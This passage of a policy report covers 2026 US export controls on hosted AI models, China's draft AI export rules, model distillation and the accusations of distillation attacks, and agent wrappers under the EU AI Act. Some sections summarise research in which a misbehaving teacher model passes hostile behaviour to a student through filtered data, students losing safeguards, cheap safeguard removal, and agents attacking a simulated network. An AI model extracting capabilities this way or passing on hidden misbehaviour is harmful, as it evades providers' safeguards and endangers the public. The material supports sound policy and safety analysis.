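Other US laws do cover hosted services. Sanctions against Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services, because the statute behind them regulates transactions, whether or not anything is exported. The statute exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a model's answers may qualify, so the government could not simply have relied on it instead. But the sanctions show that US lawmakers can write rules that cover services, and the Remote Access Security Act would have done something similar for export controls. Critics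 of the June order asked why the House had passed that bill if BIS already had the authority.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a litigation software start-up, sued the government in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint, in which Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes. Legion also raised the point about informational materials. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No judge has ruled on whether a prompt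 and a reply amount to an export.

### An old rule stretched by letter

In most of the earlier cases, a rule covered too little after delivery changed. In this case, officials applied a rule to hosted models even though it did not cover them. They used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company confidentially that it immediately needs a licence. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. In those cases the company already knew what counted as an export, and the letter only added a licence requirement. The June letter also changed the meaning of "export" for one company for eighteen days, while the bureau's website still gave the opposite advice.

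The main argument for acting without a new rule is speed. Commerce got both models switched off the same evening, while writing a rule would have taken weeks or months, which was far too long if Sacks was right about the flaw. Attackers might also have learned what to look for from a published rule that listed dangerous abilities.

But the order had considerable drawbacks. Every customer lost access, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Other companies could not tell whether they would be next, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar cyber abilities and gave no standard to explain the difference. Mayer Brown warned that on a broad reading of the letter, any firm selling AI products over the cloud to foreigners might need a licence. On a narrower reading, Commerce was concerned only with the offensive abilities of these two models.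 Five months later, a business that sells a tool for finding software flaws still has no official answer on which reading is correct.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that export control was the fastest and least accountable tool available to the administration. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaiming mandatory licensing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the letter arrived. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, but only after an outside assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions.

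Commerce had a more orderly option even without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and add them to the control list's holding category for new items. This would be fairer and would let every developer know whether its model was covered. It would not settle whether a model's reply is an export, because listing an item does not change what counts as exporting it.

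The November rule on chips is a useful comparison. BIS again acted before hearing from the public and before Congress had finished with the Remote Access Security Act, but it published the text, set a numerical threshold and applied it to every supplier. It also kept to the accepted meaning of "export" for new chips, and only the demand on existing data centres stretches that meaning. The table shows the resulting position for a Chinese company and its suppliers.

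| What the Chinese company wants | Did the supplier need a US licence before 2026? | And in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| To buy restricted chips, directly or through a subsidiary abroad | Yes | Yes |
| To rent such chips in a data centre outside the US | No | Yes, above 12 million units of processing performance, except for recommender systems |
| To rent them in a data centre inside the US | No | Apparently not |
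| To receive a closed model's weights | On paper from January 2025, but BIS did not enforce the rule | The control list no longer has an entry for weights |
| To use a hosted US model | No, under BIS's advice | No, though two models needed a licence from 12 to 30 June |

The last two rows are odd together because the only control written for copies of the weights is gone, even though a copy is the most complete and least reversible thing a lab can hand over. BIS could presumably still send a letter about a particular transfer, as it did for hosted access.

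### China's draft controls

China's proposed export controls explicitly distinguish between deploying a model overseas and hosting it for foreign users. The commerce ministry's draft, released on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could keep using it through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

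The ministry considered hosted access and left it out, presumably because Chinese companies earn money abroad by selling access and because the model itself stays in China. BIS drew the same distinction in its cloud advice and again in the 2025 control on weights. A Chinese developer also knows how the rules apply to it before it signs up a foreign customer, whereas Anthropic did not in June.

The drawback is that the rule will depend on where the servers are. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has a restricted model and wants to sell it to banks in Jakarta. It needs permission to install the model in an Indonesian data centre but not to answer the banks' requests from Hangzhou, although the banks get the same answers and could put them to the same use. Preventing misuse was one of the ministry's stated aims, and the exemption is hard to justify for that purpose unless one trusts the developer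 to watch its foreign customers and cut off the dangerous ones. The exemption works well for keeping valuable technology in the country, and it gives developers a reason to keep their servers in China.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance until the final list comes into force.

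## Distillation: copying a model's abilities through its outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. A developer can do this by paying for a hosted model's answers, while the teacher's weights stay on its provider's servers. Controls on chips and weights limit who can build or hold an advanced model, but they do much less to prevent distillation. The law usually treats the student as a new model, with its own developer, training compute and launch, and the teacher's safety duties do not pass to it.

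### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, turning the scores into probabilities and picking a token. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described a way to train a student to match those probabilities. The developer first softens them with a "temperature", T. If the teacher gives token i the score z_i, its softened probability is:

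p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a sentence begins "For her headache she took", and the teacher scores "aspirin" 6, "ibuprofen" 3 and "gravel" 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95, 4.7 and 0.2 percent. At T = 3 they are 67, 24 and 9 percent. A student trained only on the right answer would learn that "aspirin" was correct. With the softened probabilities, it also learns that "ibuprofen" was a sensible alternative and "gravel" was not, so it learns more from each example.

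The student's own probabilities, q_i, use the same temperature. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = T² × Σ_i p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

The loss is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Raising the temperature T weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly T², and the multiplier at the front of the loss offsets this. Developers often add a second term that rewards the student for predicting the correct answer.

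This method needs the teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary. A developer has them for its own models and for any model whose weights it has downloaded, but a hosted service reveals a few of them at most. When only text is visible, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. For an answer y to a prompt x, the loss is:

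L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The student is now trained only on the token that the teacher picked. If the teacher writes "aspirin" in 95 answers out of 100 and "ibuprofen" in most of the others, the training data still reflects those frequencies. Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss differs from the first one at T = 1 only by a constant that does not depend on the student. Both methods therefore push the student towards the same result, though the second needs more examples. The second method requires only hosted access, because a provider has to show customers the model's answers even if it hides the intermediate reasoning.

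### The compute arithmetic

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason before answering, and six smaller models distilled from R1. One of them had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and started from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's answers.

A standard estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, D was 4 billion and the distillation took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. That is about one thirteen-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training on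 the answers three times would raise the total to 2.3 × 10^21, still far below the threshold.

A fair count of the computation includes the student's pre-training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 4,500 times as many as the distillation used.

| Step | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
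|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student on 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35 percent |
| Generating 4 billion tokens of answers with R1 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 0.003 percent |
| Training the student on the answers | 7.7 × 10^20 | 0.008 percent |
| Total | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35 percent |

The total also comes to only 3.5 percent of the 10^26 operations that the US state laws use.

### Rules that count what a student inherits

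The EU AI Act covers part of this problem. Its Recital 111 counts the computation used to improve a model before deployment, and lists generating synthetic data (text a model writes for use in training) as an example alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow the recital, so a developer should add the computation used to generate the answers to the student's total.

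This hardly changes the result, because generating an answer takes much less computation than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the teacher uses. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, which gives the figure in the table. Even a teacher that used a trillion parameters for every token would need 8 × 10^21 operations to write the same answers, less than a thousandth of the threshold. A customer of a hosted model usually couldn't calculate this, since most providers don't publish their models' size.

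Counting the teacher's own training would make more difference, but the recital does not list it, and it would not always bring the student over the threshold. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Adding that to the student's total gives 6.7 × 10^24, still below the threshold of 10^25. With a newer teacher, the rule would cover too many models. If the teacher's training took more than 10^25 operations, every student would exceed the threshold, including one that fits on a phone and can only summarise emails.

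New York's original RAISE Act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's compute had cost more than $5 million. The cost condition was presumably meant to spare small projects. If a rented Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, distilling the 32-billion-parameter student would cost about $1,300, and pre-training it about $6 million. A student like this would have met the cost condition only if that cost included pre-training that another company had paid for. R1 would not have qualified as a frontier teacher, because its training used well under 10^26 operations.

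The March 2026 amendment removed the clause and adopted California's way of counting compute. Under that method, the compute used to train a model counts toward another developer's total if that developer builds on the model's weights, but not if it trains on the model's answers.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This seems the better approach in principle, since it applies however the model acquired its abilities. But somebody has to notice the model and test it. The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a student model that stays a year behind may never qualify, even if it can do everything that worried regulators about last year's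 best model.

Providers of general-purpose models must also document where their training data came from, which could help the AI Office identify a teacher model. The Act's open-source exemption can remove that duty, but exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training content. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a firm that only fine-tunes an existing model on a teacher's answers will rarely use enough compute to count as a model provider.

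### How much ability passes to the student

DeepSeek's results from January 2025 are old but unusually clear. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 US competition mathematics exam, and the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5 percent and the student 62.1 percent. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size, from the same Qwen base, by trial and error without R1's answers. That model scored only 47 percent on the mathematics exam, so for a small model, learning from R1's answers worked much better than trial and error.

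Distillation can work with few examples. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The student's score on the same exam rose from 27 to 50 percent, and to 57 percent when the researchers made it reason for longer. The exam has only 30 questions, so these figures are rough.

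A thousand answers cannot contain much mathematics, so Qwen probably learned most of it in pre-training and learned from the answers to work through problems at length. If so, distillation partly brings out ability the student already has, and a student with weak pre-training would gain much less. That counts against rules that treat a student as a copy of its teacher.

For the large Chinese models of 2026, the evidence is less direct. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that an American developer tested a new open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) in September and found it about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees believe that much of China's apparent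 progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, but the test results cannot show how Zhipu's model acquired its ability to build exploits.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, has better evidence of dependence. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans said that American companies' improving safeguards against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If losing access to American models slows Z.AI down, distilling them was presumably useful. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI's engineers are evidently doing more than copying. In the same week, the company released GLM-5.4, a model a quarter of the size, which it says can match much larger models because of a new design.

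### How much safety behaviour passes

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic offers no test results for this, but there are good reasons to expect it. Some of a hosted model's safeguards are filters that run separately from the model, and a student cannot learn these filters by training on the model's answers. A student can learn to refuse dangerous requests, but only if its developer includes refusals in the training data, and a developer who wants a model that is better at programming has little reason to collect them.

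Distillation can even weaken safeguards that the student already had. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 was less safe than the safety-trained Llama model it started from. DeepSeek developed both R1 and the distilled model, so the decline in safety did not result from illicit access.

Unwanted behaviour may pass from teacher to student more easily. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls and had it write only number sequences. A student trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. When the researchers used a teacher they had trained to misbehave, its student gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

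The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it is a bigger worry for a lab that distils its own models than for one that copies a competitor's. The effect still means that a developer cannot establish that a student is safe by reading the training data, so a rule requiring tests of the finished student would be more useful than one requiring clean data.

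### The accusations of 2026

American developers had complained about distillation before, but in 2026 they published names and numbers, and the US government followed.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Unnamed companies and researchers | More than 100,000 requests to Gemini in one campaign |
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Disguised access in order to copy American models |
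| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June |
| 22 July | White House | Moonshot AI | Distilling Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3 |
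| September | Three US security agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 |

The entries for Google and OpenAI come from The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to Congress. Anthropic said in February that the three labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaching its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China. It said they had concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic made its June accusation in a letter to senators. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that Anthropic called the alleged extraction the largest known attack of its kind on the company, and that Alibaba did not immediately respond.

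The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a student model gained. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000, far fewer than DeepSeek's 150,000 or Alibaba's 28.8 million. Even the largest campaign would add little toward a compute threshold. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of Alibaba's alleged exchanges, assuming 5,000 tokens each, would have taken about 2.8 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/360 of the EU's threshold.

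Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the July accusation on X. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew, and that Moonshot had not replied by publication. Fable was new, and Anthropic had switched it off for more than two weeks in June, so Moonshot could hardly have relied on it for more than the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot says K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

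The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the strongest accusations in their September advisory, concluding that distillation was the core of the six companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

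It is hard to doubt that somebody made millions of automated requests to American models, since three competing companies and three agencies give similar accounts. It is less certain how much those requests contributed to the resulting models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged after the first accusations that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab, and that the debate had relied on disclosures by the companies the labs had targeted.

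### The American response

On 23 April Kratsios signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, that described "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. It promised to share information with American companies, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

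The main bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April. The version introduced a week earlier defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Officials may infer that purpose from the volume and pattern of requests. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms of service that forbid training on the model's outputs. Training that complies with the owner's terms does not count.

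The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of them. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add later attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also freeze their assets.

Whether the bill applies would depend on how a developer obtained the teacher's outputs, not on whether the student was open-weight, hosted or only for internal use. But the teacher must be closed and American-owned. If a Chinese lab distils such a model and publishes the student's weights, a second Chinese lab can distil that student without extracting anything from a closed American model. Just Security cites research suggesting that abilities already spread between Chinese labs in roughly this way, and that controls on named companies can't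 easily stop it.

Congress has not passed the bill. Just Security reported in the spring that it might become part of the annual defence bill, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. In October Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. According to Johnson (2026), in *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

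The executive branch has acted more cautiously than it has spoken. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reported that in June the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had added no company to the Entity List because of the distillation allegations, though Zhipu was already on it for other reasons. The companies' own safeguards and the November rule on renting chips have probably had more effect so far.

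The memorandum and both bills are meant to prevent or punish copying. None of them requires the student's developer to test the student for dangerous abilities or to restore lost safeguards. They protect American companies' investment and their lead over China, which may allow more time for safety work, but they don't regulate the resulting model if copying succeeds.

### Objections to a broad rule

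Distillation is ordinary practice, as even the accusers agree. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate way for labs to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Kratsios said that it plays a vital role in open innovation. A rule that applied to every student model would therefore cover most of the small models that companies sell, including many that pose almost no danger.

Johnson points out in the July article that American developers trained their own models largely on other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying, and that several lawsuits over this continue. This weakens their claim to own the abilities that others copy from their models' answers. It has little bearing on safety, since a model that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous regardless of who deserves credit for it.

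Another objection is that student models trail their teachers. DeepSeek's did in 2025, and Moonshot says K3 does now. This lag is reassuring about who leads the race, but much less so about whether a particular ability is widely available. The Zhipu model trailed the best American models of September, but it had caught up with the one Anthropic withheld in the spring. The House committees estimated the cost of removing the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

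In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation accepts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak for extraction on this scale, but wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Under the bill as introduced, a foreigner from any country could become an "entity of concern" by breaking a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and can change overnight. A Danish university group that trained a small model on a few thousand Claude answers to study how refusals break down might qualify if Anthropic's terms forbade such training. A dominant company could also use its terms, backed by federal sanctions, to stop foreign competitors from learning from its products.

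*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a narrower test that critics have suggested. It would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, with a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The Danish researchers would then have little to fear if they used their own names. The change seems right, but it would not cover data that its owner had sold willingly, and the House committees also found that American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

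## Agents built on someone else's model

Instead of distilling a model of their own, many firms put an agent wrapper, with tools and memory, around a model that another company trained. A wrapper can make the same model much better at long tasks, so a rule that sorts models by training compute may not reflect what the finished product can do. This arrangement also divides responsibility, because one firm knows the model and another decides what the agent may access.

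### What a wrapper adds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A wrapper turns some of that text into actions. The tools in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for the coding agent Cursor, let the model read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. The report writes the agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution:

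a_i ~ π_θ(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_(i−1), y_(i−1))

Here x is the task, each a is an action the agent has already taken, and each y is the result, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The list after the bar grows with every step the agent takes, but the model's weights, θ, stay the same.

Suppose a user reports that a website's login page is broken. The wrapper sends the model this report and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to search the code for "login", and the wrapper runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. In the same way, the model opens a file, changes a line and runs the tests. If they fail, the wrapper adds the error to the input and the model tries again, until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

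A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the wrapper also needs some form of memory. Cursor's model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Other wrappers have the model write a plan and tick off the steps, or run one copy to write code and another to review it.

Several copies of the model can also attempt the same task. If each attempt has a one in five chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes and the wrapper still needs a way to identify a successful attempt.

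Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a 1,000-token answer takes about 6.4 × 10^13 operations. An agent that works through 2 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10^17, or 2,000 times as many, and ten such agents take 1.3 × 10^18. None of these operations count toward a training-compute threshold, because they don't adjust the model's weights.

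### How much better the same model gets

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed the early evidence on techniques that developers apply after the main training run, including tools, better prompts, wrappers and choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. But each estimate applied to particular benchmarks, the researchers ran no new experiments, and some of the techniques involved fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

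Later comparisons of the same model in different wrappers give mixed results. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University reported scores on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent in the Princeton team's wrapper and 78 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Claude Code score rose to 95 percent after the team corrected grading errors by hand. An older model, Claude Opus 4.1, did better in the Princeton wrapper than in Claude Code, so a wrapper that suits one model may not suit another.

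LangChain, which makes software for building agents, reported in February 2026 that its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, had risen from 52.8 to 66.5 percent while the underlying OpenAI model stayed the same. The company had studied the agent's failures on that benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. In the same month, the evaluator METR compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own simpler wrappers and found no significant advantage for either. These results suggest that a poor wrapper can hide much of a model's ability, but that the difference between two decent wrappers may be very small.

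Extra computation at run time has a clearer effect. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased progress by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the person running the attack. Newer models helped more, however. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) averaged 9.8. Training is still a good but incomplete guide to how dangerous an agent could be.

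### What the thresholds leave out

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys three regimes that use training compute: the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice. None of them attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. The sample is small and leaves out the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but those laws have the same gap because they count no computation after training.

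Ansari argues that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. The hundredfold figure is an illustration and is not based on an experiment, but even a much smaller reduction would put some models below a threshold.

The survey's description of all three regimes as "silent on inference" is a little too strong for the EU. Run-time computation doesn't count towards the Act's presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Once a model is classed as posing that risk, though, its provider must assess and reduce the risks for as long as people use it. Signatories to the code of practice also commit to adjusting tools, wrappers and run-time computation when they test a model, so that the tests don't underestimate what it can do. The gap is in which models the rules cover, and it matters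 most when somebody builds a very good wrapper for a model just below the threshold.

### Two providers under the AI Act

If firm A offers its model in the EU and firm B builds an agent on it and sells the agent under B's own name, A is the provider of the model and B is the provider of an AI system. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, applies this to a company that puts its own brand on a chatbot. The company has a system provider's duties, and the model provider's duties stay with the model's developer, even if the company does modest fine-tuning.

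According to the European Commission, the model provider has to give the agent developer documentation covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. The developer may file a complaint with the AI Office if it thinks the provider is breaking the EU AI Act. The provider does not have to approve the agent or know that it exists.

B's own duties depend mainly on what the agent is for. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so B must manage its risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. An agent that books travel or writes software is usually not high-risk, and B mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. A coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it could break into a network.

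If a bank buys a general office agent from B and uses it to score loan applicants, the bank itself becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The heavier duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an agent whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months would probably not stay exempt for long.

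| What firm B does with firm A's model | B's role | What B must do |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an agent for office work or coding | System provider | Make clear that users are dealing with an AI |
| Builds an agent that ranks job applicants | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight, from 2 December 2027 |
| Fine-tunes the model lightly, then builds an agent | System provider | The same as above, depending on the use |
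| Retrains the model with more than a third of its original compute | System provider and, as a rule, model provider | Also document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data |

Supervision is split in a similar way. The AI Office oversees A's model, and also the agent if A builds it. If B is a separate company, national authorities supervise most of what B does, and they have to ask the AI Office for information about the model.

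### One third of the original compute

The last row of the table reflects the one-third rule in the July 2025 guidelines. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly, and passing the one-third threshold is only the usual sign of such a change (European Commission, 2025).

A third of the original model's training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the model was trained with 10^25, and 2 × 10^25 if it was trained with 6 × 10^25. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a firm that neither knows nor can estimate it may instead use a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

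A wrapper never reaches any of these limits, because its builder does no training. At Kimi's 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token, an agent would have to process about 52 trillion tokens to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the builder's training compute would still be zero. The broader test doesn't cover wrappers either, because it is about modifying the model. A good wrapper can change a product's capabilities considerably, but the model inside it still gives the same answers to the same text.

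According to the European Commission's guidelines, large modifications to a model that poses systemic risk shift responsibility because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how they will change that risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, and presumably of adding a wrapper. The guidelines offer no evidence for that, and the Princeton result casts some doubt on it.

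### Composer and Kimi

Cursor shows how hard it can be to tell a wrapper from a model. Customers can run its coding agent on models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or on Cursor's own Composer. When Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Users found references to Kimi and asked about them. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

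If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third limit. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base, and the newsletter *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85 percent, which would make its compute about 17 times the limit. Under the guidelines, Cursor would therefore be the provider of a modified model wherever it offered Composer in the EU.

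It might even have turned a model without systemic risk into one with it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on roughly 15 trillion more. With 32 billion active parameters, the standard formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13), or about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, as Robinson's rough fraction implies, the total was about 2.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission's method counts the compute used to train the weights a developer starts from. However, The Decoder reported Robinson's fraction as a share of pre-training alone. The total is also well below the 10^26 operations in the US state laws, so Composer 2 would not be a frontier model in California.

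| Firm | What it supplied | What it owed |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5's weights | To the public, a summary of the training content; also a copyright policy. Probably no documentation for Cursor |
| Fireworks AI | The platform where Cursor trained and ran the model | Mainly what its contracts required |
| Cursor | Composer 2 and the agent around it | To the AI Office, documentation of its changes on request; to the public, a summary of its new training data; to Moonshot, whatever the licence required |

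If Composer 2 did pass 10^25 operations, Cursor also had to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

Moonshot probably owed Cursor no documentation because of the Act's open-source exemption, though Kimi's licence makes this slightly uncertain. The licence, as quoted by a user in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users, but it may require credit. Kimi's clause seems to be a credit requirement.

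The forum user wanted to know why Composer did not show the name. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. The terms of that partnership may differ from the public licence.

The Act gave Cursor's customers less protection. It entitles firms to documentation when they build a model into their own products, which most people who use Composer inside Cursor are not doing. The company was criticized for not telling customers at launch whose model they were using, but this does not seem to have broken any duty under the Act.

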